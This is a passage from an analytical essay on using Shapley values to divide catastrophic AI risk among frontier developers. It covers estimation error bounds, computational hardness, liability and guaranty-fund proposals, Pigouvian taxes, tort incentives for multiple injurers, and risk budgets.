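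Regulators could run experiments on part of the misuse risk. They could give some test teams access to only A's and B's models, others to only C's, and so on, and compare how far each team got with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. This would actually remove access to models instead of simulating their absence, but it would not show how the companies would have behaved without each other, or how many attackers would have tried.

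### What sampling can and cannot save

The usual shortcut is to draw orders of arrival at random and average each player's marginal contributions over them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, credits Castro and colleagues with proposing this for general games in 2009. Their error bound holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, supplied bounds for finite samples. If a player's marginal contributions lie within a range of width r, the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ after

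$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random orders. For a total risk of 6% to which no developer ever subtracts, r is at most 6 points. Getting one developer's share right to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes 266 orders.

The number of players does not appear in the formula. For a hundred players, 266 orders require at most 26,600 coalition values out of about 10³⁰. But with seven developers, 266 random orders would almost certainly pass through all 127 coalitions, so sampling would not reduce the computation. Maleki and colleagues also suggest sampling each coalition size separately, which helps when a player's contribution depends mainly on how many others came before it.

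Calculating the Shapley value exactly can be hard even when every coalition's value is easy to look up. In a weighted voting game, a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota, as in the bridge and pond examples. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) strengthened an earlier result by showing that calculating the Shapley value in these games is #P-complete. That makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for doing that.

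*Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) notes that even deciding whether a player's share is above zero is NP-complete in these games, so no known method always answers quickly when there are many players. In a bridge-type risk with hundreds of contributors, a regulator might be unable to tell whether a small contributor was a null player.

But hardness results describe how the work grows with the number of players, and here there are only seven. Each share averages 64 marginal contributions, which a spreadsheet can handle. The obstacle is the 126 missing coalition values, which sampling does not supply. Maleki and colleagues assume an "oracle" that returns the value of any coalition on request. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) instead assumes that the analyst has values only for coalitions that someone else happened to draw. The standard sampling methods can then need exponentially many observations,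 because they depend on choosing which coalitions to look up. A regulator of AI developers has only one observation.

If only the total risk is known, the Shapley shares could be any division of it. For example, any set of shares that adds up to 6% would be the Shapley shares if the developers' risks simply added and each developer's own risk equaled its share. *A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (2025) proposes averaging the Shapley value over all the complete games that fit the known values. When only the total is known, this average gives every developer the same share. The method also requires every piece of the risk function to be zero or positive, but overlapping risks have negative pieces, like the −1 for the future that A and B shared.

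### How far errors spread

Suppose that an analyst has estimated every coalition's risk, and that each estimate may be wrong by as much as e in either direction. The empty coalition's risk is zero by definition. A marginal contribution is the difference between two estimates, so it may be off by 2e, except when the developer comes first, where it may be off by only e. Each developer comes first in 1/n of the orders. Its share may therefore be off by

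$$\frac{1}{n}\,e+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)2e=\Bigl(2-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)e$$

The worst case occurs when the analyst underestimates every coalition that includes the developer and overestimates every coalition that doesn't, or the reverse. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) gives a slightly looser bound of 2e for any game. It also cites a 2024 result that the error for a group of players can grow logarithmically with the number of players, which would matter to anyone adding up shares by country.

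Suppose seven developers together create a 6% risk, known to within 2 percentage points. Even if the analyst knew the risk from each of the 126 smaller groups of these developers equally well, which is a generous assumption, one developer's share could be off by as much as 3.71 points. That is more than four times an equal share of 0.86 points.

Such an error doesn't require strange assumptions. If the analyst believes that the seven developers are perfect substitutes, every coalition has an estimated risk of 6% and each developer's share is 0.86 points. The true risk might be 8% for every coalition that includes A and 4% for every other. Each coalition's estimated risk would then be within 2 points of its true risk, but A's true share would be 4.57 points, more than half of the total, and the other six developers would have 0.57 each.

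Many errors do less damage. If the analyst has overestimated every coalition's risk by a third, every share is also a third too high, but each company's percentage of the total is correct. If every estimate is 2 points too high, each of the seven developers' shares is only 2/7 of a point too high. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) shows that random errors in the coalition estimates also tend to have a small effect. If those errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in a share has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, though that is still two thirds of an equal share.

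We can't expect the errors to be independent. An analyst who misjudges A's safeguards will misjudge them in all 64 coalitions that include A, which is close to the worst case. If the human experts were right, the language models in the cyberattack study also made correlated errors.

One response is to charge each agent only the smallest share consistent with the evidence. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the example with seven apparent substitutes, if no developer can lower the risk, each developer's smallest possible share is 0.57 percentage points. The charges then add up to 4%, compared with an estimated risk of 6%, so protecting each company from overcharging leaves a third of the estimated risk outside the budget.

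### Assumptions that replace estimates

A regulator can reduce the number of estimates by assuming some structure in the risk.

| Assumption about seven developers | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Developers interact only in pairs | 28 |
| Two types, three developers of one and four of the other | 19 |
| An attacker uses the most dangerous model | 7 |
| Risks are independent | 7 |
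| All developers are identical | 1 |

If developers interact only in pairs, the regulator needs seven stand-alone risks and 21 risks for pairs. A developer's share is its stand-alone risk, plus half of any extra risk and minus half of any overlapping risk in each pair it belongs to. If the seven developers are of two types, three of one and four of the other, a coalition's risk depends only on how many of each type it includes, so the regulator needs 4 × 5 − 1 = 19 risks. In the highest-risk and independent cases, the stand-alone risks determine the risk of every coalition.

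Every row after the first replaces estimates with an assumption about the missing worlds, and the error bound doesn't cover mistakes in that assumption. For example, if the regulator treats the seven apparent substitutes as identical, it needs only the total, and an error of 2 points in the total moves each share by just 0.29 points. But A's true share is 4.57 points, and a better estimate of the total wouldn't reveal that.

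Some of these claims can be tested. The assumption about pairs predicts a total for all seven developers, which a regulator can compare with a separate estimate. A large gap would show interactions among three or more developers. Test teams could also check whether combinations of models help an attacker more than the best single model does. If they do, the highest-risk rule is wrong. There is no comparable experiment for loss of control, or for a race in which companies respond to one another, so the structure has to come from theory.

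## Using the shares for liability and for a risk budget

Even with good estimates of every coalition's risk, a regulator would have to decide how to use the shares. It could use them to divide liability after a catastrophe, charge companies in advance, or limit how much risk each company may create.

### Dividing the damage that one company cannot pay

The closest proposal for AI companies, Friedman's (2025) *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, concerns who pays for the damage. It starts from the fact that no company can pay more than it has. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic engineered with AI could cost more. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it causes. Its victims bear the remaining cost, so the company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay.

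Friedman would make the other frontier companies cover that part. This would work like a state guaranty fund, which pays out when an insurance company becomes insolvent. Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which Friedman suggests approximating with a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a formula of this kind to set its charges.

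Friedman expects the main benefit to be that companies would watch one another. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to press for audits and common safety practices, and to share tools for controlling AI systems. Companies now have little incentive to develop such tools because others can easily copy them. The companies might insure one another through a mutual fund, as many large American law firms do, and charge safer members less.

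Suppose the three companies, A, B and C, have risks of 1%, 3% and 6%, and an attacker always uses the most dangerous model. C's model causes $500 billion of damage, and C can pay only $100 billion. If A and B are about the same size, Friedman's formula assigns each of them $200 billion of the remaining $400 billion. Dividing it in proportion to their Shapley shares, 0.33 and 1.33 percentage points, would assign $80 billion to A and $320 billion to B.

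Friedman wants safer companies to pay less, but the inputs he lists mostly measure size. If a company greatly improved its safeguards without shrinking, its Shapley share would fall, but it would owe the same as before under his inputs. However, an auditor can check computing power and revenue, while the Shapley share depends on the risk in a world without C, which nobody can check.

A regulator could also divide the whole $500 billion by Shapley shares, which would assign $28 billion to A, $111 billion to B and $361 billion to C. A and B would owe something even if C could pay for everything. Friedman's scheme instead charges the company whose system was involved until its money runs out, which is division by participation. That requires a court to find one company liable, and Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely do. A Shapley division would still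 assign shares if an attacker combined two companies' models.

If companies pay in advance, the Shapley value gives them less reason to monitor each other than Friedman's scheme does. Under Friedman's scheme, A's expected bill is 6% of $200 billion, or $12 billion. If C cut its risk to 3%, A's expected bill would fall to $6 billion (assuming that B, whose model the attacker might now use, could also pay $100 billion), so A would gain up to $6 billion by persuading C to improve. But A's Shapley share is 0.33 points whether C's risk is 6% or 3%, and if C became perfectly safe, A's share would rise to 0.5, because only B would be left to share the first point with it. Young's condition, which keeps a company from paying more when a rival becomes more dangerous, also keeps it from paying less when a rival becomes safer.

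Using the shares only to divide the excess after a catastrophe avoids this problem. A's expected bill would fall from $4.8 billion to $2.4 billion if C went from 6% to 3%, so A would still want C to improve.

Sharing the damage could also make companies less careful, since their rivals would pay part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. But bankruptcy might send the company's staff and technology to less scrupulous owners, so he also considers other triggers for the rivals' payments, such as a fixed sum, and suggests that these payments could be loans that the responsible company has to repay.

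Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Only the developer would be liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault. Insurance would be compulsory, and Trout expects insurers to monitor developers. Making only the developer liable avoids dividing the damages between a developer and, say, its customers, but if an attacker combined two rival developers' models, those developers would still have to divide the damages.

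A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay damages or receive them, so a financial scheme for that risk has to collect the money beforehand.

### Charges that add up and charges that deter

Suppose each company pays in advance in proportion to its Shapley share. In the race example, each of two companies poses a 1% risk alone and both together pose 6%, so a company that withdrew would cut the risk by 5 percentage points but save only its 3-point share. If its business were worth as much to it as avoiding a 4% chance of the damage, it would stay, even though everyone together would be better off if it left.

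The error goes the other way for the commenter's three identical companies. A company that leaves cuts the risk by 2.88 points but avoids a charge of 29.76. Suppose A's business is worth 10 points and the other two are worth 50 each. Closing A would lose 10 points of value to remove 2.88 points of risk, a net loss of 7.12. But A would close anyway, because its charge is almost three times what its business is worth.

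These errors come from requiring the charges to add up to the total. When one company changes its conduct, the change in the total must equal the change in its own charge plus the change in everyone else's. In the race, the total falls by 5 points when one company leaves, but that company saves only 3 because its rival saves the other 2. Among the three identical companies, most of the charge that the departing one saves moves to its rivals. A company's saving matches its effect on the total only if the others' combined charges stay the same. They always do when risks simply add, but rarely when risks overlap or reinforce each other.

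The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general result of this kind in 1982, for teams whose members divide what they jointly produce. He assumed that nobody can observe how hard each member works, so pay can depend only on the team's output. A member has the right incentive only if an extra dollar of output raises that member's pay by a full dollar. With three members, an extra dollar of output would have to raise their total pay by three dollars. So no division that pays out exactly what the team produces can lead every member to work as hard as would be best for the team.

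The conflict has exceptions when the regulator can base charges on more than the total risk, but the resulting charges can be strange. Suppose three companies each pose a 1% risk alone and each pair adds another 1% by racing, for a total of 6%. The regulator charges each company for its own risk and the risk added by its two pairs, minus the risk added by the pair it isn't in. Each company pays 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, so the charges add up to 6. If one company leaves, the total and its charge both fall by 3, which takes its charge from 2 to −1. The regulator would have to keep paying that company, which no longer creates any risk, for as long as the other two kept racing.

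Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who can absorb a surplus or a shortfall. A government can do this with a tax that charges each company its leave-one-out amount. This is a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax on the harm that someone imposes on others. It would collect more than the total risk in the race, and far less than the total risk in the case of the three identical companies. The treasury could absorb either result, but a compensation fund that needed the full amount could not. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists systemic risk from rapid frontier development among the costs that AI imposes on others, but argues that correcting such costs should not be seen as the only purpose of a tax.

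The leave-one-out tax can also fail, because it can be too low to close companies that should close. Suppose each of the three identical companies has a business worth 10 points. Together the businesses are worth 30 points and create a risk of 89.28, so all three should close. But each would pay the tax of 2.88 and stay open, since its business is worth more than that. A Shapley charge of 29.76 would close them all. For identical companies, comparing one company's profit with its Shapley share is the same as comparing their combined profit with the total risk.

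### Several injurers who could each take care

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows that this advantage of the Shapley value holds more generally in tort law. In its model, each injurer chooses how careful to be without knowing what the others will choose. The law sets a standard of due care at the level that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm. Anyone who meets the standard pays nothing, and the question is how to divide the damage among those who don't.

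In one of their examples, two firms can pollute a river where each fish is worth 1. If only one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Preventing the pollution costs each firm 49, so it is best for both to prevent it. But if both pollute, the but-for test limits each firm's liability to 30, the value of the fish its own care would have saved. Neither will spend 49 to avoid paying 30, so both keep polluting. If both are already careful, neither has a reason to start polluting, because a lone polluter pays 70. Under the Shapley value, each firm pays 50 when both pollute, the average of 70 and 30, so prevention is slightly cheaper.

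Lando and Schweizer's general argument assumes that the payments always add up to at least the harm beyond what would occur if everyone took due care. In any stable situation, no firm would do better by switching to due care, so each firm's spending on precautions plus its payment is at most what due care would cost it. Across all firms, then, total spending on precautions plus the extra harm is at most the total cost of due care. Since due care by everyone gives the lowest total cost of precautions and harm, any stable situation must have the same total cost.

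They prove that the but-for test can fail this way when harms overlap, as with the fish, but not when harms reinforce each other. With Shapley payments, every stable outcome is efficient, however many injurers there are.

The companies' marginal-risk clauses can create this situation. Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of success if at least one of three models is unguarded, and guarding a model costs its developer as much as being charged for 1.5 percentage points of risk. If all three are unguarded, each leave-one-out charge is zero, so no company has a reason to install safeguards. Each Shapley share is 2 points, so every company would rather install them. I find this the best economic reason for dividing liability by Shapley shares, although an equal split among the careless companies would work too, and so would the NESS test, as Lando and Schweizer also prove. They prefer the Shapley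 value mainly for its axioms and because it can account for one injurer's carelessness offsetting another's.

In Lando and Schweizer's example, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse forgets to give it. The drug would have killed the patient, a loss of 10, but the lack of treatment causes a loss of only 1. The doctor's share is 5 and the nurse's is −4. Lando and Schweizer don't allow negative payments, so the nurse pays nothing and the doctor pays the actual loss of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse would pay everything.

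The result does not contradict Holmström's, because the payments here depend on what each injurer did. If one of the two polluters takes due care, the harm falls by only 30 but that polluter saves 50. The remaining 20 shifts to its rival, whose payment rises from 50 to 70. This overcharging causes no problem as long as the standard of care is right, because no polluter gains by exceeding it.

AI companies do not meet the conditions well. Regulators would have to know what due care is, but experts disagree about which safeguards are worth their cost. The companies also don't choose simultaneously, because a company invoking a marginal-risk clause is responding to something a rival has already released. Lando and Schweizer leave out most of the complications of acting in sequence, but they suggest that holding the first injurer liable may then be enough. In the case where B copies C's weak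 safeguards, that rule would assign the whole 6% to C, and B would bear none of it.

The model also works only if companies can pay their charges, and Friedman's starting point was that they may not be able to. A company that can lose at most the equivalent of 1 point would not spend 1.5 points on safeguards to avoid a charge of 2. A company that takes due care also pays nothing for the remaining risk, so the charges give it no reason to consider whether it should build the system at all.

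The model treats harm as certain. Lando and Schweizer point out that when accidents are rare and not closely correlated, two careless acts will seldom cause the same accident, so the bad outcome may disappear. This would be reassuring for independent technical failures, but not for an attacker who can pick any of three unguarded models, because whenever the attack succeeds, each of the three would have been enough.

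### Why a share is not a permitted level of risk

A risk budget raises a different problem from liability, because it limits future risk instead of dividing the cost of past harm. Suppose the budget is 2% and the three companies with risks of 1%, 3% and 6% still create a total risk of 6%. A regulator might divide every Shapley share by three, to get 0.11%, 0.44% and 1.44%, and tell each company to reduce its risk to its scaled share.

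| Plan | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Each company's limit is its reduced share | 0.11% | 0.44% | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| Every company cuts its risk by two thirds | 0.33% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Nobody may exceed 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Capping each company's own risk at its reduced share would push the total well below the budget. If the regulator instead wanted the Shapley shares themselves to come out at 0.11, 0.44 and 1.44, every company could cut its risk by two thirds. That meets the budget exactly, but A's whole cut and part of B's don't lower the total, because the attacker would use C's model anyway. The budget is met whenever no company's risk exceeds 2%, so A doesn't have to cut anything, B has to cut 1 point and C has to cut 4.

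The reduced shares are correct limits if the three risks add. The total is then 10%, and the shares are 1, 3 and 6 percentage points. Dividing them by five gives limits of 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.2%, which add up to the 2% budget. The same method is too lenient when the risks are complements. If A and B are harmless alone but create a 5% risk together, their shares are 2.5 points each, and reducing these to fit the budget gives each a limit of 1%. Both companies already comply, since each poses no risk by itself, and the total stays at 5%.

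A regulator could avoid this last mistake by capping the Shapley shares. But each company's share depends on its rivals' conduct, so a company could not tell whether it was complying just by testing its own model. Like the capital rules for banks, the cap would also not reliably identify the cheapest ways to reduce risk.

A share is therefore an accounting figure. It says how much of an existing total to record against a company, and a budget also needs a rule for cuts. The natural rule is to choose the cheapest set of changes that brings the total within the limit:

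$$\min_x\ \sum_i c_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(x)\le \bar R$$

Here xᵢ stands for the changes that company i makes, cᵢ is what they cost, R(x) is the total risk after everyone's changes, and R̄ is the budget. The regulator needs to know how the total responds to changes by the existing companies, but not the risk in worlds where some of them are missing, which was the hardest part of calculating the shares. The regulator would have to estimate the total again whenever a company released a new model or a new company entered.

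The shares can still help to decide who pays for the cuts. In the example of the two models that are dangerous only together, suppose A could prevent the combination for $1 billion and B for $10 billion. A should make the change. Since their shares are equal, B could pay A $500 million, so that A isn't penalized for having the cheaper fix. If one company is more at fault, the regulator could weight the shares by fault before dividing the cost.

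Under this rule, companies would exaggerate their costs so that the regulator would ask someone else to cut. When attackers always use the most dangerous model, a uniform ceiling of 2% avoids this problem, because every company above it has to cut to 2%, whatever the cost. When the companies' risks add together, a uniform ceiling would not limit the total.

### The same rule for profits

Companies might be more or less willing to accept Shapley shares of risk if the same rule also determined their profits. In *What Do AI Companies Deserve?* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Mulligan applies the Shapley value to the gains from AI and argues that AI companies do not deserve all of their income, because others contributed the public data and some of the algorithms. If a model would be worthless without any one of the company's work, published algorithms and public data, the company's Shapley share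 is a third of the model's value. Mulligan himself concludes that the income the companies deserve is plausibly small.

Mulligan proposes a tax that rises with an AI system's ability. Governments can observe people's income but not their ability, so they tax income, which discourages people from working more. Mulligan argues that a government can observe an AI system's ability, so a tax on it need not have this effect. However, the tax would not closely match the danger a system poses, since a capable model with good safeguards would be taxed more than a weaker one with none.

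Other work applies the same rule to smaller groups of contributors. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) would divide revenue among the owners of copyrighted training data. *AME* (2026) divides the value of AI-generated images among training data, base model and fine-tuning. It reports a "free-riding" problem, in which weak contributors earn undeserved credit for what they would add to small coalitions. A redundant developer has the reverse complaint, that it is charged unfairly for the risk it would add to small coalitions. An AI company that wanted to stop paying weak data owners for this reason could consistently object to being charged as a redundant developer.

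According to RadicalxChange's *two radical ways to share ai ownership*, AI companies also argue that pricing each piece of data with methods like the Shapley value would cost more than the data is worth. The objection is plausible for millions of data owners but not for a handful of AI developers.

A company can appear to do more good than harm if it uses different rules to measure the two. In the commenter's model, the first superintelligence is aligned 10% of the time, so the chance of a good outcome is 9.92% with three companies and 9.6% with two. By the leave-one-out rule, the third company therefore adds 0.32 points to the chance of a good outcome and 2.88 to the chance of a catastrophe. By Shapley shares, it accounts for 3.31 points of the good outcome and 29.76 of the catastrophe. Under either rule, its harm is nine times its good. But if the company takes its Shapley share of the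 good outcome and its leave-one-out charge for the catastrophe, it can claim 3.31 points of good against 2.88 of harm.

A company could consistently have a small share of a model's gains and a large share of its harm. A company that accepted Mulligan's division might reasonably ask for a matching discount on risk. If the public supplied a third of what makes a model valuable, it also supplied a third of what makes the model dangerous. But the games used to model tort law count only wrongful conduct. The people who wrote the web pages in the training data did nothing wrong, so they are null players when a court divides the damage, even if they deserve part of the profit.

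The opposite combination is harder to defend. A company can reasonably refuse to let a formula set its profits, because its customers agreed to its prices and could have bought from a competitor. The people exposed to a catastrophe did not agree to the risk and can't avoid it by choosing another company's model.
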